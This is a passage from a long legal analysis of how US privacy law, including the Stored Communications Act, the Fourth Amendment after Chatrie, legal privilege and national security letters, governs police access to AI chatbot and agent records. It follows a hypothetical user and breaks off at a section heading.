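Investigators generally get a warrant anyway, because in *Warshak* (2010) the federal appeals court that covers Ohio held that the Constitution protects email. The Maine prompt was about five months old, within the Act's 180-day period, but much of what an agent holds after a year of use would be older than that.

Suppose Dana's employer reports the copied client list and an Ohio detective opens a case in April. Dana deleted the conversation on March 1, but the provider may still have it until the end of May. The detective doesn't yet have enough for a warrant. Under § 2703(f), the detective can require the provider in writing to preserve what it has for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. No judge has to approve this, and nobody has to tell Dana. The provider gives the detective nothing at this stage,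 and the request covers only records that already exist. With an agent, the request would also preserve the agent's memory as it stood that day, including the entry that Dana is leaving her job, even if the agent later corrected it.

The detective then subpoenas the account details, which confirm that the account is Dana's and show when she logged in. Finally, the detective applies for a warrant, and the application has to explain why the account probably contains evidence of the theft.

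A company can also skip all of these steps in an emergency. Section 2702 allows but does not require it to disclose content and other records to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure can't wait. Police often request the disclosure, and the company then has to judge the danger from what they tell it, without a judge checking the decision beforehand. OpenAI's law enforcement policy (2025) has a similar exception. Dana's remark that she can't stand her manager falls far short of this standard, but people express a lot of anger to their agents, and a nervous company could misread some of it.

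The Act does not require investigators to notify the user when they use a warrant. When they use a subpoena or a § 2703(d) order to get content, they must notify the user first, but they can delay notice for up to 90 days at a time if it might, for example, endanger someone or lead a suspect to destroy evidence. Section 2705(b) also lets a judge forbid the company to tell the user for as long as the judge thinks appropriate. Without such an order, the company is free to tell the user.

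### The argument that the Act covers prompts

The Act does not mention AI, so the conclusion that the detective needed a warrant depends on a four-step argument that Pfefferkorn, Pell and Salgado have each made.

1. A prompt is an electronic communication. The statutory definition takes in almost any transfer of writing, images or data over a network. In a passage that Pfefferkorn's slides reproduce, Salgado and Pell argue that it does not require a second person. Someone who uploads data only for their own use is still communicating in this sense, and Congress knew in 1986 that people would upload data for storage and processing.

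2. Prompts and replies are "contents", which the Act defines as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Courts have already treated search queries and web forms this way, and Pfefferkorn counts a model's reply as content even when it is an image or a video.

3. An AI company is a covered provider. It processes data for the public over the internet, so it is at least a remote computing service. Pfefferkorn thinks Salgado and Pell also regard AI companies as electronic communication services, though they do not say so outright.

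4. The government therefore needs a warrant, since that is the process the Act and the Constitution together require for content.

The government seems to agree. In the Maine affidavit, the agent cited three parts of section 2703, covering content in electronic storage, content in a remote computing service, and other records. For the last two, the agent cited the clauses that apply when investigators have a warrant. Pfefferkorn treats these citations as close to a concession. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* also lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Verizon as companies the 1986 law governs.

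The argument is stronger for agents than for chatbots. A dot's cloud computer keeps files and runs programs for one customer, which is literally storage and processing. An agent that sends Dana's note to Maria passes a message between two people, as a communication service does.

### Where the argument could fail

Pfefferkorn herself doubts the evidence from the affidavit. The agent may have taken a template for email warrants and left the citations in without thinking about what kind of company OpenAI is. The agent worked from a field office in Portland, Maine, and may not have consulted anyone in Washington. The xAI warrant can't settle the question because it is still sealed, and nobody outside the case knows which law the FBI relied on.

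No binding ruling had settled the question when the Congressional Research Service reviewed it in May 2026. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026) summarizes a panel of lawyers who thought that many chatbots fit both definitions of a provider, but accepted that the definitions are so technical and outdated that a court could be persuaded otherwise.

Investigators could argue that an AI company is the other party to the conversation. In 2005 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim under the Act against JetBlue, which had given passenger data to a government contractor. The judge held that an airline that takes bookings on a website is neither kind of provider covered by the Act. By the same logic, the airline that rebooked Dana's flight is outside the Act, and investigators can get her booking with an ordinary subpoena. An AI company can answer that JetBlue sold seats, while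 it sells computing. That seems right to the extent that the user is paying for storage and processing, but a court could see a chatbot that writes its own replies as more like a correspondent than a computing service.

A California ruling is a more serious threat to the Act's protection. The Act covers content in a remote computing service only if the company holds it "solely" to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access it for other services. In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal ruled that Meta and Snap fell outside the Act because they could access and use customers' data for their own business purposes. Lawyers for a man accused of murdering his brother had sought two years of the brother's posts and messages.

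AI companies also use customer data, monitoring chats for abuse and in some cases training models on them. If other courts adopted this reasoning, the strength of Dana's protection might depend on whether she had turned off training on her data. Pell and Salgado argue that the ruling is wrong because scanning for malware and improving a product are part of the service, and hardly any commercial platform could pass the court's test. They also point out that two federal appeals courts have treated messages that a company keeps for its users as protected backups. Their reading fits the purpose of the Act better, since Congress expected private companies to run these services for profit.

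EFF urged the California Supreme Court to hear the case and reverse the ruling, and the court agreed to hear it. If the lower court's ruling stood, the Act would no longer stop companies from selling the affected content or giving it to governments, and any party to a lawsuit could demand it. The Constitution would still limit what police could take.

Something like this may already be happening in civil cases. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, fearing that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a California judge ordered the company to give his chat logs to her lawyers. If those logs are protected content, the order is hard to reconcile with the Act. *Privacy*, part of an EFF legal guide, quotes a 2012 federal ruling that the Act has no exception for civil subpoenas.

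Congress could remove much of the doubt. One title of H.R. 7901, a bill introduced in Congress, would reform the 1986 law. It has sections on warrants for web browsing and search records and on data held by "interactive computing services", a much broader term than the two provider types in the Act.

### Memory, screenshots and the rest of the agent's file

Courts have not yet decided how the Act classifies an agent's records. The table gives the most likely classification for each type, assuming that the Act covers the provider and that investigators keep using warrants for all content.

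| Record | Likely process | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Warrant | Whether the Act covers AI companies |
| Copies of mail and files | Warrant | Little, since a copy of a letter is still a letter |
| Memory | Warrant | Nobody sent it to anyone |
| Screenshots | Warrant | The page came from a website, not from the user |
| Words an agent searched for or typed | Warrant | No human at either end |
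| Which tool the agent used, and when | Court order | The same log also holds content |
| Reasoning trace | Warrant, if the Act applies | It may be the company's own record |
| IP addresses and session times | Subpoena | Little |
| Other telemetry, such as features used | Court order | Some of it may reveal content |

The rules for remote computing services cover not only what a customer sends but also material "created by means of computer processing of communications" received from the customer. Congress had in mind something like a payroll report, but a memory entry also fits, because the model made it by processing what Dana wrote. The entry about Maria's clinic is harder because it came from Maria's letter, which the agent fetched from the mail company. Strictly speaking, the provider did not receive that letter from Dana. The best answer is that the letter reached the provider through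 her, because the agent fetched it on her instructions and with her login.

This route has a drawback for the user, because the text of the Act lets investigators demand material in a remote computing service with less than a warrant if they give notice. A warrant requirement for memory would therefore rest mainly on the Constitution and on the company's refusal to accept anything less.

A screenshot is clearly content in the ordinary sense. Pell and Salgado list photos and documents as examples, and a picture of the airline's page shows the substance of what the airline sent. The weak point is again its origin. A court that read the statute strictly could hold that the airline sent the page to a browser the provider was running, and that Dana never transmitted it. Dana would then have more protection for her request to look at the page than for the page itself, which would be an odd result.

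When the agent searches the airline's site for a flight to Lyon on Friday, one computer sends words to another and no person reads them. Salgado and Pell's first step matters most here, because if a communication needs no second person, it is hard to see why it should need a first one, given that Dana set the task. Courts have disagreed more about which parts of web traffic are content. In 2014 the federal appeals court that covers California held that the address of the page a user was viewing was not content, but said that an address containing a search term might be. So the search for "Maria Thursday" in Dana's action log is probably content. *Consent and Discovery Under the Stored Communications Act* (2009) explains that the 1986 definition of content leaves out the existence of a communication and the identities of the parties, so the 2:02 entry for the mail tool probably is not content.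 A detective with only a § 2703(d) order should get the log with the search terms removed. If the provider can't separate them, insisting on a warrant would be safer.

It is less certain how the Act applies to calls that never leave the provider. When the agent looks something up in its own memory, data moves between two programs in the same company's system, and a court might not consider that a communication.

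Of these records, the reasoning trace is the most likely to fall outside the Act. The model writes it for its own use, the user may see only a summary or nothing, and the company may keep it to find faults in the model. But the trace should count as content, because the model creates it by processing Dana's words and it usually repeats her request, so it contains information about the substance of what she wrote. If a court instead treated it as a record about a customer, a § 2703(d) order would be enough. If the court treated it as an internal engineering file, the police could use a grand jury subpoena. They could then read the model's guess about why Dana wanted the plan without showing probable cause, unless she had a constitutional objection.

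### Stricter rules in California

States can give their residents more protection against their own police. California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act, in force since 2016, requires state and local investigators to get a warrant for the content of a communication and for most data about it, including times and IP addresses. Only basic details, such as a subscriber's name and contact information, are exempt. So a Los Angeles detective would need a warrant for most of the telemetry that an Ohio detective could get with a subpoena or court order. The law also requires police to notify the person they are investigating, although a judge can delay the notice. Defendants can ask a court to exclude evidence that police obtained in violation of the law.

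The law does not bind the FBI or other states' police, even when the provider is in California. Another California statute requires the state's companies to honor a warrant from an Ohio court as if a California judge had issued it. In its brief to the California Supreme Court in the Snap case, the ACLU of Northern California (2025) argued that state law would not adequately protect Californians if the federal Act stopped applying to companies like Meta.

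### Searching the suspect's own device

Investigators can often get chats without going to the provider. The Act regulates what companies disclose, so it does not apply when police read chats on a suspect's phone. In a vandalism case that the Congressional Research Service describes, police seized a suspect's phone and say the suspect gave them the passcode and agreed to a search. They found conversations in which the suspect had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. The Service's other examples of chat evidence come from cases of fraud and child exploitation, and from an arson prosecution over the Lachman and Palisades fires. There, the government alleges that the defendant asked ChatGPT whether you are at fault if your cigarettes start a fire.

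Police don't always need a device to obtain AI chats. When FBI agents searched the home of Benjamin Heppner, a defendant in a securities fraud case, they seized 31 documents recording his conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which he had used to prepare possible defense strategies. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Rules Client's AI-Generated Materials Are Not Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* explains that the judge rejected his claim that the documents were privileged. In a 2026 murder case in Florida, prosecutors quoted the defendant's alleged questions to ChatGPT about putting a person in a garbage bag, according to Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations*. Such filings don't always make clear whether the chats came from a company or a device.

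Since *Riley v. California* (2014), police have generally needed a warrant to search a phone unless the owner consents. Dana's phone may store little more than a list of chats, but if she is signed in, the app can load the rest from the provider's computers. If she consents to a search, an officer scrolling through the app could read months of conversations and open the list of tasks the agent has completed. In *Riley*, the federal government conceded that police who search a phone during an arrest may not go on to files stored elsewhere. The law is less settled on how far a general "yes" to a search extends into a cloud account, so someone in Dana's position would do well to ask exactly what the officer wants to see.

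Investigators can also use the two routes together. In the xAI case, the FBI learned from a browser history which company to ask. Facts found on a device can also turn a suspicion into probable cause to obtain the provider's much fuller records.

### Dana and Maria under the Act

| Question | Dana, in Ohio | Maria, in Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand the records? | Any federal, state or local agency in the US | The same agencies; a French prosecutor can't use the Act directly |
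| Who approves, and on what standard? | A judge on probable cause for content, a judge on a lower standard for most other records, and usually no judge for account details | The same |
| Which agent records does it reach? | All of them with a warrant | The same |
| Whose data does it cover, and where? | Her whole account, with Maria's letter in it | Her own account, if a US company controls it |
| Does anyone tell the user, and who can object? | The company may tell her unless a judge forbids it; the company can object before it complies | Nobody has to tell her about a demand for Dana's account |

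Maria is not a US citizen and has never lived in the United States, but the Act can still protect her. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California held that it protected the Hotmail account of an Indian citizen imprisoned in Australia, because Microsoft kept the emails in the United States. OpenAI's company structure may complicate a demand for Maria's account. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area through an Irish subsidiary that operates under Irish law, so an American detective may need to deal with a different company from the one that holds Dana's account.

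Dana may learn of the warrant only when prosecutors charge her. Even if the detective had used a subpoena where the Act required a warrant, Dana could not get the chats excluded on that ground, because the Act does not provide for that. She could sue, but a company that relied in good faith on a court order or warrant has a defense. Pell and Salgado's proposed reform would let courts exclude evidence for certain violations of the Act. For now, to keep the resignation letter and the freelance plan from a jury, she would have to show that the police violated the Fourth Amendment.

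## Chatrie v. United States and constitutional protection for records held by companies

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. If Dana asks a judge to keep her agent's records from a jury, the judge will ask whether the police carried out a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable, which usually requires a valid warrant. If getting the records was not a search, the Fourth Amendment does not limit the police and Dana can rely only on the statutes. For 50 years, most of the argument about company records has been over whether obtaining them is a search.

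### Bank slips, phone numbers and email

Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no such expectation in his checks and deposit slips. He had given the information to the bank voluntarily, its employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and he took the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a landline. The third-party doctrine comes from these two cases. Read broadly, it would remove constitutional protection from nearly everything Dana's provider holds.

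In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee made an exception for email. It held that people reasonably expect the contents of their email to stay private, even though a company stores them, and that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let investigators get those contents without a warrant.

The Supreme Court limited the doctrine itself in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had obtained a suspect's cell-site records, which show the towers his phone connected to, from a phone company with a court order under the Act but no warrant. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that they reveal far more than checks or dialed numbers do, and that people don't really choose to share them, because a phone creates them whenever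 it is in use and modern life requires a phone. The Court called its ruling narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that some lower courts have been reluctant to extend it to other kinds of data.

### The credit union robbery

On May 20, 2019, an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot. Witness accounts and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but the police learned nothing more. In June they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to report the phones that were inside a marked area at a given time. The resulting case reached the Supreme Court as *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

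The warrant went to Google because more than 500 million people had turned on its Location History service. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. The police drew a circle with a radius of 150 meters and proceeded in three steps:

1. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been in the circle within half an hour of the robbery.
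2. The police picked nine of the 19, and Google supplied two hours of each one's movements, inside and outside the circle.
3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google named them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it.

Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the data. The judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which applies when police reasonably relied on a warrant later found invalid. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, then held that there had been no search. When the full court reheard the case, its judges split 7–7 on that question and affirmed the trial court's decision in one sentence.

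### How the justices divided

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the police had searched Chatrie. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, including Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh.

Kagan relied mainly on *Carpenter*. Location History was more precise than cell-site records, with about 720 readings a day compared with 101, and it let the police look back at anyone's movements with almost no effort. It was also more the user's own than cell-site records were, since people used it as a personal journal and could edit it. Kagan compared it with "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which users regard as private even when they are stored on Google's servers.

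The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that one trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that the Fourth Amendment has never exempted small searches. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. Police who can choose any two hours from a complete record also have the power that comes with the whole record.

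The government also argued that the third-party doctrine applied because users had to switch Location History on, and only about a third of account holders had done so. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. She added that almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires some choice, and that they don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

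Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would abandon both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He asked instead whether the data was among Chatrie's "papers" or "effects", and concluded that it was Chatrie's property because Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it. Gorsuch compared storing the data with Google to handing car keys to a valet, who doesn't become the car's owner.

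In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the Court should not have taken the case because Google had moved Location History onto users' own phones in July 2025 and the good-faith exception would keep the evidence admissible however the Court ruled. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only this part of the dissent. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) also concludes that Chatrie will almost certainly gain nothing from the ruling, but notes that many other apps, such as Starbucks', still collect customers' locations.

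On the main question, Alito and Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought *Miller* should control. The police had asked for two hours of data centered on a public place, from a service Chatrie chose to use. Alito, writing only for himself, added that nobody could now tell whether police need a warrant for Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments.

The Supreme Court sent the question of the warrant's validity back to the Fourth Circuit, which must decide whether each of the three steps had probable cause and a specific enough description. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled against steps two and three because the warrant gave the police no criteria for choosing whom to look at more closely. The police first asked for more data on all 19 users and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. Three of those nine had traveled to or from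 places such as homes, a school or a hospital.

### From location data to agent records

*Chatrie* never mentions AI. A lawyer seeking to extend it to Dana's agent would argue that the agent's records are revealing, that they come from ordinary use, and that storing them with a provider does not waive her privacy. Each premise is open to objection.

Dana's records contain her reasons for wanting to quit, the state of her savings and a letter she never sent, so it is hard to deny that they are revealing. The government's better argument is that *Chatrie* concerns location data. Suarez and Mieczkowski, who think chat logs deserve protection, accept that *Chatrie* alone doesn't establish it. They would rely on *Warshak*, because a user writes a prompt and entrusts it to a company, as with an email. Kagan's comparison of location data to email also supports them, since protecting location data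 for its resemblance to email would make little sense if email itself had no protection. The comparison is not a binding ruling on email, but five justices signed it, so the government's objection is weak for the copies of Dana's mail and calendar that her agent holds.

The objection to the premise of ordinary use is that Dana chose to pay for the agent and to link her mail, calendar, bank and browser to it. Alito's dissent contains a hypothetical that fits her almost exactly, in which Chatrie hired a travel agency that planned his trips and kept a detailed record of them for its own business. Alito wrote that until the late 19th century, a grand jury could have demanded that record without any search taking place.

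Kagan's reasoning answers most of this, because she refused to let protection depend on how many people use a feature or whether they had to turn it on. But she also stressed that Google had pushed people into Location History without telling them how much it recorded, and someone who connects a bank account to a paid agent has made a more deliberate choice. She also reasoned that people aren't really sharing their location data, because they have no particular wish for Google to look at it, whereas Dana does want her agent to read her mail and act on it. The best reply is that Dana wants software to process her mail but doesn't want the company's staff to know what it says. A spam filter also reads email, and *Warshak* protects email anyway. That reply is persuasive, but ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) lists when data is "truly shared"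 among the questions the Court left open.

The objection to the last premise is that users agree to terms that let the company review their chats, train models on them and disclose them. OpenAI made a version of this argument in August 2026, when it asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms saying that prompts may go to third parties, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports. That January, a federal court handling copyright claims against the company had found that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to ChatGPT.

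But Chatrie had agreed to terms too. Alito pointed out that Google told its users it could use their location data for advertising and share it with law enforcement, but the majority still found a search. Gorsuch noted that a tenant can object to a search of a house that belongs to someone else. So ordinary terms of service probably don't defeat Dana's claim against the police, even if they defeat a claim against the company. The *Warshak* court left open a different result where a provider announces that it will inspect its customers' mail, though, and prosecutors could argue that an AI company's monitoring for abuse is similar.

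The argument is therefore strong for content but not settled. The Supreme Court had not ruled on prompts when Suarez and Mieczkowski wrote in July 2026. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that courts are more likely to protect data the more a user treats it as his own and the more it reveals. Congress and the companies could not take away a constitutional rule, so it would matter most if courts decided that the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover AI companies.

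### Dana's conversations, action log, memory and telemetry

Dana's conversations have the best claim to constitutional protection because they are a dated, first-person record that she can reread and delete, which is close to Kagan's description of a journal. The message about her manager and the resignation letter are content under *Warshak*, so the police should need a warrant for both.

Dana's claim to constitutional protection is stronger for some parts of her action log than for others. Like Location History, the log lets someone reconstruct a day long afterwards. Her claim is also stronger than that of the caller in *Smith*, who knew which number he was dialing. Her agent picked many of the pages itself, so it is hard to say that she knowingly exposed them. Her claim is weaker for the purchase entries, because *Miller* is still good law and Alito's view that purchase histories fall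 under it went largely unanswered. Protecting the log wouldn't hide her flight, since police could learn of it from the airline or the bank, but it would matter for steps recorded nowhere else, such as the agent copying the client list into the "Freelance plan" folder.

Memory may be the most revealing record, but it is also the hardest to classify. Kagan relied partly on users' ability to consult and edit their location data, and Gorsuch relied heavily on it. OpenAI doesn't let users view or delete individual dot memories, so a prosecutor could describe them as the company's own notes on a customer, much like a bank's files. Dana's lawyer would answer that phone users never see their cell-site records either, and *Carpenter* protected those. That answer should succeed, though it doesn't help with Gorsuch's property test. Oddly, a product that gives users less control over memory may also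 leave them with a weaker constitutional claim to it.

Telemetry has the least protection, because session times, device identifiers and tool names resemble the phone numbers in *Smith*. Location data is an exception. If the agent's app records where Dana's phone is, *Chatrie* covers that data directly, even for a single hour. Protection for a long run of IP addresses is less certain, although Google used IP addresses as one source for Location History. ZwillGen expects that a court order under the Act may no longer be enough for some sensitive non-content data.

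Police can obtain even protected records without a warrant in a real emergency. The Supreme Court's ruling expressly left this exception in place.

### Whether Maria can object to a search of Dana's agent

Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a defendant can't have evidence excluded on the ground that the police violated someone else's privacy. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978). Justice Alito cited *Rakas* in *Chatrie* to argue that the church inside the geofence was irrelevant, because Chatrie claimed no privacy there.

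Maria wrote the letter about the clinic, but courts have generally held that a sender's expectation of privacy ends once the letter reaches the recipient. Her privacy claim is even weaker for the copy in Dana's agent, and weaker again for the memory entry. Gorsuch's approach wouldn't help her either, because she has no right to edit or delete anything in Dana's account.

The Fourth Amendment probably would not protect Maria from a search of her own agent. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply when US agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Maria is a French citizen in Lyon, and paying for an American company's service is a weak connection to the United States. She could argue that her records, unlike the homes, may be in the United States, but that probably wouldn't change the result. Her protection would then come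 from the Stored Communications Act, which can cover foreigners, and from European law.

### Reverse searches for prompts

Suppose the detective in Ohio is investigating the theft of a client list and has no suspect. The detective could ask the provider for every account whose user had asked the agent how to take clients from an accounting firm. Agent records could also let the detective ask for every account whose action log contains a certain file name, or whose memory shows that the user is leaving such a firm. The results might include Dana, whom nobody had suspected.

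The Constitution requires warrants to describe what police may search because general warrants once let officers search wherever they liked. Reverse searches pose a problem because police have no particular reason to suspect any one of the people whose records the company checks.

Ohm argues that reverse searches probably violate the ban on general warrants and that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorize them. His proposed section 2703A would ban them by default and allow only geofence warrants. To get one, police would have to be investigating a serious crime and show that they needed the technique. A judge would oversee each step, and the law would cap the number of people police could identify. A reverse search for prompts would stay illegal unless Congress added an exception for it. Ohm expects such demands because chatbots hold a "gold mine of evidence", according to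 Stanford CIS's *The SCA Requires a Warrant for AI Users’ Prompts and Models’ Responses* (2026).

The government argues that a warrant can be specific about the information without naming a person. In *Chatrie*, it said that police had probable cause to believe that Google's database held evidence of the robbery, and that this was enough. The law professor Orin Kerr has a theory that helps answer the complaint about scale. In *Revised Version of "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that when a computer scans a huge database, the extent of the search depends on what the scan is set to show a human. On that view, a scan of 100 million accounts for one very unusual prompt might search only the few accounts it returns. This is a good argument for a narrow request like the one in Maine, but a much weaker one for a request about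 a common question.

Courts disagree about geofence warrants, and the Supreme Court did not settle the matter. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held in *United States v. Smith* (2024) that geofence warrants are general warrants and can never be valid. It still let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, as Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* reports. In 2022 a trial judge in San Francisco excluded geofence evidence, partly under California's stricter privacy law.

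State supreme courts have split over constitutional protection for search terms, the closest thing to prompts. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's court recognized a privacy interest in Google searches under the state constitution. Because searching is a form of expression, it also required warrants for search records to meet an especially strict standard. Suarez and Mieczkowski think this reasoning applies more strongly to prompts. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* contrasts *Seymour* with *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that police needed no warrant for a reverse keyword search. *Kurtz* is harder to defend after *Chatrie*, but it may survive because location data and search terms are different enough. *Hey You, Get Out of My Cloud Data!*, a student note in the California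 Law Review, attributes such varied results to the reasonable-expectation test and proposes a property-based rule.

Google's experience suggests how quickly the technique could spread. The company received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By 2021 they made up over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. Police used them to investigate murders, but also stolen pickup trucks and smashed car windows. The safeguards came largely from Google, which developed the three-step process with law enforcement, and police applied it unevenly. Postal inspectors in one case relied on a single warrant for all three steps, while a county detective in Minnesota got a separate warrant before asking for names. Google could answer these demands until it moved the data to users' phones.

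In a brief supporting Chatrie, Graham (2026) warned that upholding the warrant in that case would encourage reverse searches of many other kinds of data, including chatbot records. If an AI company began to answer such demands routinely, police would probably ask it at least as often as they asked Google.

A match would also be weaker evidence with an agent than with a search engine, because the agent may have chosen the words itself, and a memory entry may record something the user never said. A judge should ask for more than a match before approving a search of the whole account.

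### Heppner and legal privilege

Privacy law determines what the police must do to get Dana's records. Legal privilege can stop them from reading or using certain records even with a valid warrant. The main ruling on AI conversations is *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), which concerned 31 documents that the FBI found in a fraud defendant's home.

Bradley Heppner knew he was under investigation when he wrote these reports with Claude, and he later gave them to his lawyers. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and Rakoff found that the reports lacked at least two of those elements, if not all three. Claude is not a lawyer, and the conversations were not confidential because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Heppner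 had also not consulted Claude at his lawyers' direction. If he had, Rakoff suggested, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent, as an accountant sometimes does.

Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking, and these reports were Heppner's own work.

The passage on confidentiality doesn't decide whether the Constitution protects the privacy of a chat, though prosecutors may quote it against anyone who claims that protection. Heppner's lawyers did not challenge the warrant, and the FBI took the documents from his home, not from Anthropic. Privilege is also easier to lose than privacy. If Dana tells a friend what her lawyer said and then writes it in her diary, she has probably lost the privilege, but the police still need a warrant to take the diary from her desk.

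Other judges have been more protective of people who prepare their own cases. *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case, protected work product made with AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*. In June 2026 Justice Rhonda Fischer, a state judge in Nassau County, New York, blocked a subpoena for an OpenAI user's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit, treating them as legal research and work product, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). The same month, in *United States v. Kim*, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to cancel a warrant to OpenAI for a securities-fraud defendant's records. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that the judge left the defendant free to claim privilege for particular items later. The disagreement is over whether work product includes what people prepare for themselves, and Rakoff's reading is the narrower one.

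Rakoff held that any privileged information Heppner typed into Claude lost its protection because he had shared it with a third party. With an agent, privileged information could reach the provider without Dana typing it. If she hires a lawyer and then asks her agent to organize her week, it may read the lawyer's emails without being told to. Merely storing such emails with Google doesn't normally waive privilege, and an agent that reads them for her seems more like a mail program than a friend she confided in. But a judge who followed Rakoff closely could point to the provider's right to train on the text. Until courts decide, it is safer to keep a lawyer's mail out of any account the agent can open.

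### Dana and Maria under the Fourth Amendment

| Question | Dana, in Ohio | Maria, in Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand the records? | The Amendment gives nobody this power; it limits federal, state and local authorities in the US | It does not limit French authorities |
| Who approves, and on what standard? | A judge, on probable cause and a specific description, if getting the records is a search | Probably no constitutional requirement for her own account |
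| Which agent records does it reach? | Conversations and copied mail very likely; action log and memory probably; telemetry mostly not, except location | Probably none |
| Whose data does it cover, and where? | Her own account, wherever the company stores it | Not her letter in Dana's account |
| Does anyone tell the user, and who can object? | She can object in court once prosecutors use the records against her | She can't object to a search of Dana's account |

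Even if Dana proves that the police violated her rights, the jury may still see the resignation letter. Under the good-faith exception, courts admit evidence that police obtained by relying on a warrant unless, for example, the police misled the judge, the judge rubber-stamped the application, or the warrant was so plainly defective that no reasonable officer would have trusted it. Warshak won his argument about email, but the court still refused to exclude the emails because the agents had relied in good faith on the Stored Communications Act. An Ohio detective who took Dana's conversations without a warrant today would have a much weaker good-faith argument, because *Warshak* has been the law there since 2010.

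## National security letters and administrative subpoenas

Some federal agencies can demand records without first going to a judge or a grand jury. The FBI does this with national security letters, which it uses in spying and terrorism investigations. Other agencies use administrative subpoenas, which officials issue under laws written for particular kinds of investigation, such as customs cases. An investigator can use either tool to find out who Dana is, but should not be able to get her conversations with either one. The FBI and technology companies disagree about how much more than her identity the FBI can get with a letter.

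Suppose Dana's employer has a client that makes parts for the Navy, and the FBI suspects a foreign intelligence service of gathering information about that client. After learning that someone has copied the employer's client list, the FBI opens a counterintelligence investigation of Dana.

### Who signs a letter

The FBI's power comes from 18 U.S.C. § 2709, titled *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*. The FBI director may sign a letter or delegate the job to senior officials, down to the special agent in charge of a field office. The signer must certify in writing that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation of international terrorism or spying. Relevance is an easy standard to meet, and nobody outside the FBI has to review the certification before the letter goes out.

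The letter must identify a specific person, entity, phone number or account. That should rule out a reverse search, such as a demand for every customer whose agent opened a certain website. An investigation of a US person (roughly, a citizen or permanent resident) also can't be based solely on activities that the First Amendment protects. Dana's posts about politics alone would not be enough.

The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives the totals for 2023 to 2025. The 2022 figures come from the previous edition.

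| Year | Letters | Requests in those letters |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,941 | 32,617 |
| 2023 | 11,158 | 32,946 |
| 2024 | 10,854 | 37,267 |
| 2025 | 8,865 | 29,203 |

A letter that names three email accounts counts as three requests. Of the 2025 requests, 7,519 concerned 1,962 US persons, 14,004 concerned 3,819 other people, and 7,680 sought only basic account details (Justice Department, 2026). The FBI may count one person twice if it spells the name two ways. The totals also include letters to banks and credit agencies under other statutes, so they don't show how many went to technology companies or, more specifically, AI companies.

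### The dispute over transactional records

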